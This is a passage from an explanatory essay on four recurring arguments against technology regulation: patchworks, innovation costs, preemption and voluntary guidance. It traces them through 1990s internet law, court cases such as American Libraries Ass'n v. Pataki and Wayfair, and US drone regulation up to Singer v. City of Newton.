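# Four arguments against technology regulation, from the internet to AI: patchworks, innovation costs, preemption and voluntary guidance

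## What are the four arguments, and what would count as evidence for them?

Proposals to regulate a new technology in the United States tend to face the same four arguments. The patchwork argument is that differing state or local laws burden a product or service sold nationwide. The innovation-cost argument is that a rule will reduce investment, market entry or new products by more than its benefits justify. The preemption argument is that federal law should displace state law. The voluntary-guidance argument is that standards or commitments with no legal penalty for ignoring them should come before binding rules. Companies, trade groups and politicians have made these arguments about the internet, drones, self-driving cars and artificial intelligence (AI), as well as older products.

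The chief executive of the data company Scale AI has said of AI that "we cannot afford a patchwork of 50 different state standards". Pat Garofalo collected this and similar remarks in Boondoggle's *Beware Corporations Whining About a 'Patchwork of State Laws'*. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (2025) that carmakers called for national standards in the 1960s, once New York and Pennsylvania began to consider emission limits alongside California's.

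House Speaker Mike Johnson made the innovation-cost argument in September 2026, when he warned that a moratorium on AI development would mean "we will lose our edge to China", as NPR reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Critics have similarly accused the federal agencies that regulate medicines and nuclear power of slowing innovation.

The White House made the preemption argument in March 2026, when it urged Congress to replace state AI rules with a uniform federal set, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, made a similar argument about car safety in 1999, when it told the Supreme Court that judge-made law was "notoriously ill-suited to the establishment of nationwide standards". The Congressional Research Service quotes that passage in *Federal Preemption* (2023), a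 legal primer for Congress.

On voluntary guidance, Johnson left restraint to the AI companies: "If they want to slow it down, they should." The Clinton administration took a similar position on the internet in 1997, when it made private-sector leadership the first principle of its framework for electronic commerce.

Advocates often combine these arguments. Richard Pierce urged the Trump administration to preempt state law because "a chaotic combination of inconsistent rules" might hold back both AI and self-driving cars. Domenic Powell disputes Pierce's position in The Regulatory Review's *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism*. But a person can accept one of the four arguments and reject the others, so each needs its own evidence.

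### Why states act first, and how federal law displaces theirs

American states have a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare, which courts call the police power. The federal government has no such general power, so Congress must base each law on a power the Constitution grants it. A state legislature can therefore legislate on a new technology as soon as enough of its members want to.

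Congress is often slower because its members disagree about what to do or whether to do anything. Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, argued in December 2026 that states had stepped in on AI because Congress had not acted. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that a state may also legislate strategically, to show that an approach works or to strengthen its bargaining position before a federal rule arrives. They cite a New York University count of 107 laws relating directly to AI, passed by 41 states in 2024.

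Preemption is the displacement of state or local law by federal law, or of local law by state law. Federal preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation explicitly identifies the state laws it displaces. For example, a 2018 Federal Communications Commission order repealed the agency's net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. The order also preempted any state measure that would impose "more stringent requirements" on broadband (quoted in LegiSource's *Federal Law as Law of the Land*). A federal appeals court struck down that part of the order in 2019.

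In implied preemption, a court infers from the structure and purpose of a federal law that Congress meant to displace state law. The court may find that federal regulation fills the whole field, as it does in nuclear safety, or that the two laws conflict, either because nobody can comply with both or because the state law obstructs what Congress wanted. An industry can win on implied preemption even when the statute's preemption clause does not expressly cover the state claims. This happened in the Honda case for which the Chamber of Commerce wrote its brief, where the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety regulation displaced injury claims under state law. Courts sometimes start from a presumption that Congress did not mean to override the states' police power, but the Congressional Research Service describes the Supreme Court's use of that presumption as inconsistent.

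Federal rules also differ in whether they set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids stricter state rules. The Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, sets a floor: a state law that gives consumers more protection does not count as inconsistent with it. The broadband order was intended to set a ceiling. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that a ceiling makes one institution's decision at one moment final, so an error or an outdated rule can last, while a floor leaves states and courts free to respond. Free-market writers reply that this finality is an advantage because a manufacturer can plan around a rule that no one else will change.

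A moratorium, meaning a time-limited ban on making or enforcing certain laws, can block state laws without replacing them with federal rules. The ten-year AI moratorium in a 2025 budget bill would have done this, but the Senate removed it by a vote of 99–1, as Law360 reported in *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that Congress has usually supplied a federal rule when it preempted state ones. They read Supreme Court precedent to mean that Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates the private parties involved.

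### What each argument assumes, and how to test it

The patchwork argument is that rules should be uniform for products that companies sell nationwide in much the same form, because the added expense of complying with different state laws exceeds what residents gain from their state having its own rules. Uniform rules can be strict, and they don't have to be federal, since states can copy a model law.

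If the patchwork argument is right, there should be laws that conflict and measurable costs that come from their differences. Laws that vary only in strictness do not fully conflict, because a company can often follow the strictest one everywhere. It then bears the cost of a strict rule, which an equally strict national law would also impose. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, gave a possible example of real conflict at the same December 2026 event. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. This is a real difficulty, but a single national law could contain the same contradiction. His worry that states will define AI products differently fits the argument better. Schruers also predicted that small businesses would suffer most and that some services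 would leave some states, and researchers could measure both.

The number of state laws is poor evidence for or against the patchwork argument, because many of the 2024 AI laws set up study groups or funded research. States also coordinate. Powell, in The Regulatory Review, cites a joint system for examining state-regulated banks. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Scholar Authors Discuss Their Books on Preemption Part Two* sets a stricter standard. It limits the case for uniformity mainly to conflicting physical mandates and very large losses of economies of scale, and calls such cases rare.

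The innovation-cost argument combines a causal claim with a value judgement. The causal claim is that a rule raises the cost of a product or delays it, so some firms invest less or stay out of the market. The value judgement is that what those firms would have made was worth more than the harm the rule prevents, so lawmakers should drop or weaken the rule. Evidence for the causal claim would be less investment or fewer new firms than in a comparable place without the rule. The comparison is needed because investment can boom even under a rule that holds it back, and can fall for reasons unrelated to any law. If a firm moves to another state, the state it leaves loses something, but the country as a whole may lose nothing. Even a well-measured fall in investment doesn't settle whether the rule was worthwhile, because someone must still put a value on the accidents or frauds it prevented.

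Supporters of preemption must also argue that the problem is national and that Congress or a federal agency will write a rule at least as good as the states' rules and keep it current. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that past preemption of state technology laws had three main purposes: to stop conflicting laws from fragmenting a national industry, to keep one outlier state from setting policy for everyone, and to use federal expertise. If the argument for preemption is right, a single national rule should produce better results, such as lower costs with no loss of protection.

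Preemption can make regulation too weak or too slow. Powell recalls that a federal banking agency stopped states from enforcing their consumer laws against national banks before 2008, and blames the resulting gap for much of the predatory lending that followed. The financial crisis had many causes, and this episode alone cannot show how much preemption contributed. A sole federal regulator can also become a bottleneck, as critics say has happened with medicines and nuclear power. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, accepts that national consistency has value but wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, so his objection is to weaker federal rules.

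Supporters of voluntary guidance argue that it should come first because technology changes faster than the law, early rules will lock in mistakes, and companies have their own reasons to behave well, such as reputation. Evidence for this argument would show that companies changed their conduct without penalties. Since a company can commit to what it already does, its conduct has to be compared with its earlier practice or with that of similar companies that made no commitment. Companies may also comply because they expect binding rules or lawsuits if they don't, in which case the law deserves part of the credit. Saying that guidance should come first also implies that binding rules will follow. If they never do, the argument has in practice been an argument against binding rules.

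### Central and local rules in economic theory

Economists have a standard way to think about which level of government should act, though they developed it for public services such as parks and schools. The case for local control is that it can "adapt public outputs to local tastes and circumstances" (Oates, 2002, *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*). The case against it is that one place's policy can benefit or harm residents of another, effects known as spillovers. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) describes a two-community model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate in which local provision is better when spillovers are weak, because the gain from suiting each community's preferences outweighs them, and central provision is better when spillovers are strong.

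A similar calculation applies to product rules. Suppose two states of equal size want rules of strictness a and b, and each suffers a loss equal to the square of the distance between the rule it wants and the rule it gets. A national rule set halfway gives each state a loss of (b − a)²/4, or (b − a)²/2 in total. Separate rules avoid that loss but impose an extra compliance cost F on companies that sell in both states and a spillover cost S on outsiders. The national rule is better only if F + S exceeds (b − a)²/2. Complaints about a patchwork concern F, but the comparison also depends on how far apart the states' preferences are. A defence of local choice that ignores F is equally incomplete.

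Economies of scale make F large. Fu and Phillips-Robins give commercial aviation and drug development as examples, and they put the development of large AI models in the same class because a model costs a great deal to build but little to serve to one more customer. They judge states better placed to govern many uses of AI, such as mortgage decisions and self-driving cars, where local conditions and existing state expertise matter more.

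Spillovers can be a reason for a stricter national rule as well as a looser one. A state that regulates a nationwide product may regulate too much because it ignores costs to people elsewhere, or too little because it ignores the safety they would gain.

A second advantage of local control is that it lets governments experiment. Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state may "serve as a laboratory" without risk to the rest of the country, and *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (Oates, 1999) surveys research on this "laboratory federalism". The benefit depends on other governments studying the results, and if a state's product rule changes what companies sell everywhere, the rest of the country is exposed to the risk too.

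### A repertoire of arguments

In *Contentious Performances*, the sociologist Charles Tilly found that people making public demands in a given time and place "learn a limited number of claim-making performances" and mostly keep to those. London boatmen brought a complaint to the Lord Mayor in 1768, and opponents of a grain tariff held a public meeting and petitioned Parliament in 1834, both using established methods. Tilly calls such a stock of methods a repertoire and holds that it changes gradually, through experience and outside constraint. By analogy, an argument repertoire is a stock of ready-made arguments that advocates reuse when a new technology or bill appears.

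In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), the economist Albert Hirschman identified three types of argument that opponents of reform have used since the French Revolution. He observed that these opponents seldom attack a popular goal directly. Instead, they claim that the reform will have the opposite of its intended effect (perversity), change nothing that matters (futility), or endanger an earlier achievement (jeopardy). *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) uses jeopardy more broadly, to cover harm to any other goal, including economic growth.

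In that broader sense, the innovation-cost argument is a jeopardy claim. It becomes a perversity claim when an opponent says that a safety rule will cost lives by delaying a safer product. The patchwork argument is usually a jeopardy claim about the national market, but it is also partly a perversity claim when opponents predict that a law will hurt small firms it was never aimed at. The argument for voluntary guidance is partly a futility claim when supporters say that any binding rule will be obsolete by the time it takes effect. Preemption doesn't fit the scheme well, because a person can want strict regulation and still want Congress to write it.

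Supporters of regulation also have stock arguments. Looking back on his work in an article for The American Prospect, Hirschman listed one of them, the warning that disaster will follow unless a reform passes at once, and advised reformers to give it up. Another is Brandeis's description of states as laboratories, which Fiefia applied to AI in 2026 and which Garofalo concedes has become a cliché.

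Repetition doesn't make an argument false, since the same problem may have recurred. A writer in the Mises Review also objected to Hirschman that anyone who shares a proposal's aims has almost no way to oppose it except with the arguments he describes. The patchwork complaint is older than the internet. Food manufacturers made it about labels in the 1980s, and Garofalo finds it in tobacco companies' efforts to have states override city smoking bans and in manufacturers' campaigns against state recycling laws. He adds that companies complain selectively, since business groups sued to block a national rule against non-compete agreements while lobbying on the same subject state by state. This selectivity is a fair reason to doubt their motives, but it does not show how much differing laws cost.

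Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur but doubted that they are common. He thought side effects more often reduce a benefit without cancelling it, as when drivers wearing seat belts take slightly less care. Most local accounts of a 1936 land reform in Colombia said it had backfired because landowners responded by evicting their tenants. Hirschman studied the history and concluded that critics had "unjustly defamed" the law, which had achieved much of its purpose.

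## How did internet policy in the 1990s shape the arguments?

In July 1997 the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a policy paper on how governments should treat business on the internet. It set out five principles. The private sector should lead, and governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade. Any necessary laws should be predictable, minimal, consistent and simple. Governments should also recognise that the internet was unlike telephones or broadcasting, and apply the same principles across state and national borders.

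The paper contains three of the four arguments. The administration made the innovation-cost argument when it warned that unnecessary regulation would reduce the supply of online products and raise their price. It preferred industry self-regulation, partly because government rules were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". It also worried about a patchwork, since inconsistent state and local taxes could stifle internet commerce and inconsistent injury laws could increase litigation. But on taxes and contracts it sought cooperation among the states rather than preemption. It asked state and local governments to agree on a simple common approach to taxing online sales, and it wanted every state to adopt the same model law on electronic contracts.

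President Clinton turned the principles into instructions to federal agencies on July 1. In the White House's *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997), he told the Treasury to work with the states to oppose new taxes that discriminated against internet commerce. He also gave officials twelve months to encourage industry to adopt effective privacy codes.

The preference for self-regulation was conditional. The administration said it would reconsider its privacy policy if industry's efforts failed, and that children's data might require government action. It thought electronic payments might eventually need regulation. It also wanted more law where sellers depended on legal protection, as with copyright, and it promoted encryption systems with recoverable keys, partly to help law enforcement.

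Both parties supported this approach to commerce. Republicans controlled Congress. Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, worked together on two of the decade's main internet laws, Section 230 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act. Support for the approach was weaker on speech. In 1996 Congress passed, and Clinton signed, the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online.

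### The New York case

New York passed its own version of that law in 1996. The state law made sending a minor sexual material "harmful to minors" over a computer network a felony, punishable by one to four years in prison. It covered non-commercial speakers as well as businesses. People had a defence if they made reasonable efforts to keep minors out, for example by requiring a credit card or an adult access code.

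The opposition came mainly from people worried about free speech. Media Coalition, an association that defends free expression, says it urged Governor George Pataki to veto the bill on First Amendment grounds and went to court when he signed it. The fifteen plaintiffs included the American Library Association, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), booksellers, publishers, small internet providers and Peacefire, a group made up mostly of minors.

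Loretta Preska, a federal judge in Manhattan, blocked the law in June 1997 in *American Libraries Ass'n v. Pataki*. She began by comparing the internet to a highway or a railroad, which made the dormant commerce clause relevant. Under that court-made doctrine, states may not unduly burden interstate commerce even where Congress has not acted.

Her main factual finding was that people who published online could not know where their readers were. Most internet addresses did not show a user's location, and some were misleading. For example, Dan Burk, a law professor in New Jersey, still used an account at a California university. A website could not block New Yorkers, and even an email between two New Yorkers might pass through other states on the way. The law therefore applied to websites everywhere, whatever their owners intended.

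Preska concluded from this that the law was probably unconstitutional for three reasons. One was that New York was in effect governing conduct in other states. The artist Rudolf Kinsky testified that he had taken images off his online studio because he feared prosecution. Preska observed that an artist in California who wanted to show work to a buyer in Oregon would run the same risk.

She also found that the law's burdens far exceeded its benefits. New York could do little about foreign websites, and it already had laws against child pornography and against luring children. A state investigator who had spent more than 600 hours on online crime had found only two possible cases of the kind the new law addressed, and neither led to a prosecution.

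Her remaining reason was the patchwork argument. The Supreme Court had struck down an Arizona limit on the length of trains and an Illinois rule on truck mudguards that clashed with one in Arkansas. Preska thought websites were worse off than railroads or truckers, because those could change equipment at the state line or go round the state. Even fifty identical laws would not solve the problem, because communities disagree about what is indecent. She concluded that the internet must be a "national preserve" where only Congress could legislate, since inconsistent state laws "could paralyze development of the Internet altogether".

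The evidence for that last claim was thin. The witnesses showed that the New York law had frightened some artists, librarians and booksellers, but this was the effect of one strict law, not of a conflict between several. Preska also cited an Oklahoma law that resembled New York's and a Georgia law that banned anonymous communication online. A website that named its author and kept sexual material away from minors could have obeyed all three. Her point about community standards was stronger, because a publisher cannot look up in advance what a jury in another state will find offensive.

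Preska left the free-speech claim undecided because the Supreme Court was about to rule on the federal law. The Court struck down that law's main indecency provisions the same month, which left neither New York nor Congress with an enforceable rule of this kind. A federal judge in Georgia blocked that state's law on the same day as Preska's ruling, according to the ACLU's *New York Judge Prohibits State Regulation of Internet* (1997).

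### Burk's argument from competition between states

That autumn, Burk, whose earlier work Preska had cited, supported her conclusion in a journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. *How State Regulation of the Internet Violates the Commerce Clause* (Burk, 1997) starts with the benefits of different state laws. States compete for residents and businesses, as Delaware does by offering good corporate law, and people can leave a state that governs badly. This works only if each state's rules stay within its borders. If any state can regulate any website, a business cannot escape a bad law by moving.

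He recognised that a business could follow the strictest state law everywhere unless the laws conflicted, as when some states required a disclosure that others prohibited. If they did conflict, he expected many firms to stop trading online. He accepted that the strictest rule might sometimes benefit consumers enough to justify its cost, but he objected that no state could then try a more lenient one, so the states would no longer work as laboratories.

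Burk gave the example of some New Jersey securities regulators, who took the view that any investment offer readable in the state had to meet its requirements, even if nobody there invested. He thought that Congress should write any national rule and that states should otherwise regulate their own residents. Under this approach, Minnesota could punish Minnesotans who gambled online, and New Jersey could make its residents certify that they had investigated an online investment before buying it. This would keep state law within state borders, but it would put the burden of preventing fraud on its most likely victims.

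His case for national rules is more careful than a complaint that fifty laws are too many. But like Preska's ruling, it depends on the fact that online businesses lacked the technology to tell where their customers were.

### The reply from Goldsmith and Sykes

Federal judges followed Preska in blocking similar laws in New Mexico, Michigan and Virginia, partly or wholly on commerce clause grounds. Goldsmith and Sykes (2001), both law professors at the University of Chicago, warned in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that the same reasoning would invalidate nearly every state law on internet communications, including laws on gambling, libel and consumer fraud.

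Goldsmith and Sykes pointed out that companies in the United States have always faced differing state laws. States have their own rules on injuries, securities, franchises and taxes, and a company that sells nationwide must learn them. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that a telephone pornography company had to bear the cost of screening calls from places with stricter standards. That case concerned a federal law and the First Amendment, but they saw no reason to treat a website differently under the commerce clause.

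Goldsmith and Sykes also argued that a law is not objectionable merely because it imposes costs on people in other states. If a factory pollutes a neighbouring state, a rule that makes it pay will raise its prices everywhere, but may still leave the country better off. That depends on whether the penalty is in proportion to the harm. Suppose each sale does harm *t* to outsiders and a state charges the seller a penalty *p*. If supply and demand are straight lines, the net gain to the whole country is proportional to *p*(*t* − *p*/2). The gain is greatest when the penalty equals the harm, and becomes a loss only when the penalty is more than twice the harm. Goldsmith and Sykes accepted that a state may set the penalty too high if it ignores the costs elsewhere.

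They noted that Preska had relied on findings about the technology from a 1996 case. By 2000, several companies were selling software that estimated a visitor's location from their computer's address. It identified the right country 90 to 98 percent of the time and the right state 80 to 95 percent of the time. These figures came partly from a company that sold such software, and the method worked less well for America Online's 25 million customers. Age checks were more developed. One company had issued about three million adult access codes, which some 46,000 websites accepted.

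Goldsmith and Sykes did not think these systems had to be perfect, just as laws against selling beer to minors are useful even though some minors have fake identification. A French court had recently taken this approach to Yahoo, whose American auction site offered Nazi memorabilia that was illegal to sell in France. After experts estimated that Yahoo could identify about 90 percent of French users, the court ordered it to block those it could reasonably identify.

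They denied that the doctrine requires uniform laws. In their reading, the cases on "inconsistent" regulation were about rules whose differences created burdens that outweighed their benefits. They gave the example of one state requiring advertisers to put "ADV" in an email's subject line and another requiring "ADVERT". A sender could use both labels, but nobody would gain from the second. A court might reasonably ask the second state why it had not accepted the first state's label.

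Goldsmith and Sykes did not claim that the pornography laws did more good than harm. They thought criminal penalties might be excessive and that burdens on adult readers raised a free-speech problem. They noted that New York would struggle to extradite a website owner who had never been there, which made the law less of a threat to outsiders but also less useful. On the whole, they thought Congress was better placed than judges to weigh such harms. Congress had been learning from the states, and one federal bill on unsolicited email followed California's law.

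### Later rulings, from spam to pork

State v. Heckel tested these arguments against a Washington State law that prohibited senders of unsolicited commercial email from disguising where a message came from or using a misleading subject line. In March 2000 a trial judge struck the law down, repeating Preska's warning about paralysing the internet and adding that senders might face "fifty different standards of conduct". Goldsmith and Sykes replied that a duty to be truthful helps commerce, and that telling the truth is easier than forging an address. The Washington Supreme Court reversed in 2001 and upheld the law for similar reasons. Two years later Congress replaced many state email laws with the CAN-SPAM Act.

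The US Supreme Court considered the cost of differing state rules in South Dakota v. Wayfair (2018). It allowed states to make online merchants collect sales tax, including merchants with no shop, warehouse or staff in the state. The justices acknowledged that states tax different goods at different rates and that this could burden small businesses, but they expected software to reduce the burden. South Dakota had also exempted merchants with few sales in the state.

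National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023) went further. The Supreme Court rejected pork producers' challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, although most of the affected farmers were in other states. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (Goldsmith and Volokh, 2023) explains what the ruling means for websites. The justices agreed unanimously that a state law is not invalid merely because it affects conduct elsewhere, which removed the first of Preska's grounds. They disagreed about how to weigh a law's burdens against its benefits, but a majority preserved that test. Four justices said that the doctrine does not protect a company's preferred way of operating. The producers could change how they kept their pigs, separate the pork meant for California, or leave that market.

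Goldsmith and Volokh argue that internet companies have the same choices now that they can locate their users. They also doubt that a separate rule against inconsistent state laws survives Ross. But the Court still gives special protection to interstate transport, and Preska had compared the internet to a railroad. Goldsmith and Volokh respond that laws about online content do not regulate the cables and protocols that carry it. Because Ross was about pork, no majority decided that question.

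David Post's *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2023) had replied to an earlier article in which Goldsmith and Volokh made the same argument about location. Post was one of the scholars who had argued in the 1990s that local law could not govern the internet. He now accepted that a website can find out where its users are, but said this was easy compared with knowing what the law requires there. Suppose an employer in Maryland posts a job advertisement that mentions age and excludes Scientologists, and someone in California opens it. The website must then work out what both states' laws require, and perhaps county and town laws too. The United States has more than 38,000 county, municipal and township governments.

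Post even argued that location software had increased the burden on websites. In his view, a website in Kansas could ignore New York's law in 1997 because it could not identify New Yorkers, and now it has to identify them and obey. But the website could ignore the law only because a court had blocked it. The software adds work if the website would otherwise have no duty to follow New York's rules, but it saves a great deal of work if the website would otherwise have to follow them for every visitor in the world. Post and his opponents disagree partly because they start from different assumptions about what duty a website had to follow New York's law.

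His best point is about small businesses. A lemonade stand in Massachusetts deals only with Massachusetts law unless it expands, but a website is available in every state from the day it opens, and its owner must pay for software to block residents of other states. States can solve much of this problem by exempting small operators, as South Dakota did, or by accepting reasonable efforts as a defence. Large companies have a weaker complaint, because many already sort users by location for advertising and pricing.

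### The tax moratorium and Section 230

In October 1998, Congress overrode state law on internet taxes with the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred states and localities from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. States that already taxed access could continue. The Act also barred multiple taxes on electronic commerce, such as two states taxing the same sale without crediting each other's tax, and discriminatory taxes, such as a tax on books bought online but not in shops.

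Congress extended the original three-year ban several times and in February 2016 made it a permanent limit on state power. It also ended the exception for the older access taxes, effective mid-2020.

Under the Act, states could still apply ordinary sales taxes to online purchases. Many online sellers did not collect them because of an earlier Supreme Court rule that a state could require only businesses physically present there to do so. Any advantage that untaxed online sellers had over shops therefore came mainly from this rule rather than from the Act. The Court abandoned the rule in Wayfair.

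The growth of the internet after 1998 is weak evidence that the Internet Tax Freedom Act worked, because the internet was already growing quickly. A better test would compare states that kept their access taxes, such as Texas and Wisconsin, with states that the Act barred from introducing them. Internet use became widespread in both groups, so the ban cannot have been essential, though it may have sped adoption by making access cheaper. The Act is better evidence that Congress can stop one narrow conflict, double taxation, without taking over the rest of state tax law.

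Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act, protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Its preemption clause lets states enforce laws that are consistent with this protection but bars lawsuits and liability under state or local laws that are inconsistent with it. For example, a state cannot hold a website liable for a user's defamatory comment as though the website had written it. The clause therefore sets a ceiling on websites' liability for users' posts, which states cannot raise.

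### From the internet to a general rule

"Permissionless innovation" first described how the internet worked. Anyone could connect a computer or launch a service without asking the network's owners. Burk wrote in 1997 that there was "no one to ask for permission to join the network". Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, turned the phrase into advice for governments in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. He argued that new technologies of all kinds should be legal by default and that governments should deal with harms after they appear.

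The argument for this rule is that nobody can predict which products a permission requirement will prevent. A regulator sees the accidents it allowed but not the inventions it blocked, so it tends to be too cautious. Few people in 1990 could have predicted search engines or online auctions, and an agency that had to approve each new website would probably have delayed many such sites. Thierer and others presented the American internet as proof that letting companies launch products without permission works.

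But a network owner's permission is different from a government's. Supporters of net neutrality used the same idea to argue for regulation, because they feared that broadband companies would start deciding which new services could reach customers. The general rule also no longer depended on the facts that had made the internet a special case. Goldsmith and Sykes noted in 2001 that sellers of wine, cars and cigarettes know where they are sending their goods, even for online orders. Preska's main reason for keeping the states out is therefore much weaker for physical products. A mistake on a website is also often easier to correct than an injury.

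A further objection is that light regulation was only one of several possible causes of American success. The Clinton administration acknowledged in its 1997 framework that government had helped finance the internet's early development, although it credited private companies with most of the later expansion. American firms also had a large national market with one main language, strong research universities and plentiful venture capital.

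According to Preska's opinion, the internet had fewer than 90,000 computers in 1989, more than a million in 1993 and more than 9.4 million in 1997, about 60 percent of them in the United States. The American lead therefore predates the framework, her ruling and the tax moratorium, so none of them can have created it. Supporters of permissionless innovation can answer that these measures protected a freedom companies already had. But that freedom depended partly on regulation. Most home users reached the early internet over telephone lines, and federal rules had long required telephone companies to let customers attach their own equipment, including modems.

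## How were the arguments used for drones?

Anyone could join the early internet, but planes in the United States "move only by federal permission", as Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1944. In 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airspace, declared that drones count as aircraft, so a company needed a federal rule or exemption before it could fly one commercially. States and cities could not grant that permission, but they claimed authority over what drones do near the ground, under their existing powers over privacy, trespass and land use.

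Snead and Seibler (2017), in *Cooperative Federalism and Low-Altitude Drone Operations*, trace the uncertain boundary between these powers to United States v. Causby, a 1946 Supreme Court case. The Court rejected the old doctrine that landowners own all the air above their land, which would have made a transcontinental flight a trespass against thousands of people. But it held that they own at least the low airspace they can use, without saying how high that goes. Most drones fly in or near this disputed layer.

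### The FAA's patchwork warning

About 45 states considered restrictions on drones in 2015. That December, the FAA's lawyers responded with the *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Fact Sheet* (2015), warning that if many towns regulated flight, a "patchwork quilt" of restrictions could limit the FAA's ability to control air traffic and keep aircraft safe.

The lawyers took this reasoning, and much of the wording, from a 1973 Supreme Court case about a night curfew on jets at the airport in Burbank, California. The Court feared that if other cities copied the curfew, "fractionalized control" of take-offs and landings would worsen congestion and make flying less safe. Airline schedules are connected, so a curfew in Burbank can delay a plane in Chicago, but restricting a drone that photographs roofs in Burbank would not. The argument still applies to drones that share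 airspace with other aircraft. The FAA had some reason to worry about those, since pilots reported 780 suspected drones in the first eight months of 2015, compared with 238 in all of 2014. These reports show a need for safety rules, but they aren't evidence that differing local rules had caused any danger.

The FAA asked states and cities to consult it before they restricted flight paths or altitudes, banned drones from a city, or required safety equipment or training. It left them free to require warrants for police drone surveillance and to ban voyeurism with drones, armed drones and hunting with drones. According to the National Law Review, 23 states had passed drone laws by 2016, and most of them concerned privacy, police use or hunting. Most state laws therefore dealt with matters that the FAA had left to the states, and the patchwork of flight rules was largely a prediction.

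### The preemption clause and the Drone Federalism Act

The industry tried to prevent that patchwork through the Senate's 2016 bill to renew the FAA's powers. Section 2152 would have displaced state and local laws on the design, altitude, flight paths and purpose of drones, and on operator training. It would have taken effect immediately, before the FAA had written rules on those subjects, as Senator Dianne Feinstein complained in the Congressional Record's *Section 2152 of the Federal Aviation Reauthorization Bill* (2016).

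When Feinstein, a California Democrat, tried to remove the clause, ten companies and trade groups wrote to the Senate to defend it. The signatories included the drone maker DJI, the Consumer Technology Association and several groups representing conventional aviation (McNabb, 2016, *Industry Protests Feinstein's Proposed Drone Amendment*). They predicted "a complicated patchwork of laws" that might make flying less safe and would burden companies with compliance costs. Feinstein answered that a fifth of the country's reckless drone incidents had happened in California, and that its crowded cities needed their own rules.

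The industry also used the innovation-cost argument to support regulation. The Small UAV Coalition's *Coalition Endorses Senate FAA Reauthorization Bill as Amended by Committee* (2016) warned that the United States might fall behind other countries "without a regulatory framework in place". The coalition's members included DJI and Amazon's delivery-drone business. They wanted federal regulation because the alternative was a near-ban on the flights they hoped to sell.

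The senators managing the bill agreed to drop Section 2152 and put the change in a package of 26 amendments. One senator blocked the package over an unrelated dispute, so the Senate passed the bill 95 to 3 with the section still in it. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how many senators supported preemption. Congress enacted a shorter FAA law that July without the section.

In May 2017 Feinstein and three colleagues from both parties introduced the opposite proposal. The U.S. Senate's *Drone Federalism Act of 2017* (2017) would have let states, localities and tribes set "reasonable restrictions" on drones within 200 feet of the ground or a structure, such as speed limits, quiet hours and bans near schools. The FAA would have kept the preemptive power it needed for the safety and efficiency of interstate air travel. The bill would also have stopped the FAA from authorising flights in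 the lowest 200 feet above private property without the owner's permission.

FAA rules let most commercial drones fly up to 400 feet, so the bill left a layer of airspace in which they could cross a neighbour's land without permission. But it also required permission, at any height, wherever a drone could interfere with the enjoyment of property. A delivery company could not have known in advance where that was, so the industry had good reason to object. In *Clearing the Air*, Turner and Baxenberg argued more broadly against local control, saying that safe airspace needs one regulator and not "40,000 municipal governments or millions of individual property owners".

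Snead and Seibler, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, called the patchwork argument "overblown" for drones. They expected a delivery drone to fly a few miles from a local depot and an estate agent's drone to stay over one property, so most operators would deal with only one or a few local governments. FedEx and UPS already obeyed the traffic laws of every town they served. DJI's software already kept its drones out of forbidden areas and could also apply local rules. Goldsmith and Sykes had made a similar argument about websites and location software. The argument is convincing for short flights but weaker for a drone that crosses a dozen suburbs, because software can identify where a ban applies but cannot provide a route around it.

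The bill died in committee. The FAA's Drone Advisory Committee, which included more company executives than local officials, also split over how much authority local governments should have. *Drones, Airspace Design, and Aerial Law in States and Cities* (Skorup, 2022) found that Congress had still not clarified the matter. By then, Transportation Department officials had told congressional auditors that navigable airspace for drones begins at "the blades of grass".

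On privacy, the federal government relied on voluntary guidance. In May 2016 companies, trade groups and some civil-society organisations agreed on privacy practices for drone operators in talks convened by an agency of the Commerce Department. These included giving people notice, where practicable, before recording them, and avoiding deliberate filming where people reasonably expect privacy. The city of Newton, Massachusetts, went further that December, banning drone surveillance and setting a $50 fine for anyone who broke its drone rules after one warning.

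### Singer v. City of Newton

Newton's ordinance led to the first major court test of local drone rules. Michael Singer, a resident with an FAA drone licence, challenged four of its provisions. These required owners to register drones with the city and banned flights beyond the operator's sight, over city property without the city's permission, and below 400 feet over private land without the landowner's permission. The Consumer Technology Association and the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International, both of which had signed the 2016 letter, filed a brief in the case.

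In *Singer v. City of Newton* (Young, 2017), Singer argued that federal law filled the whole field of drone regulation. Judge William Young disagreed, because the FAA had said that state and local governments might be best placed to deal with matters such as privacy. But he found that all four provisions conflicted with federal law.

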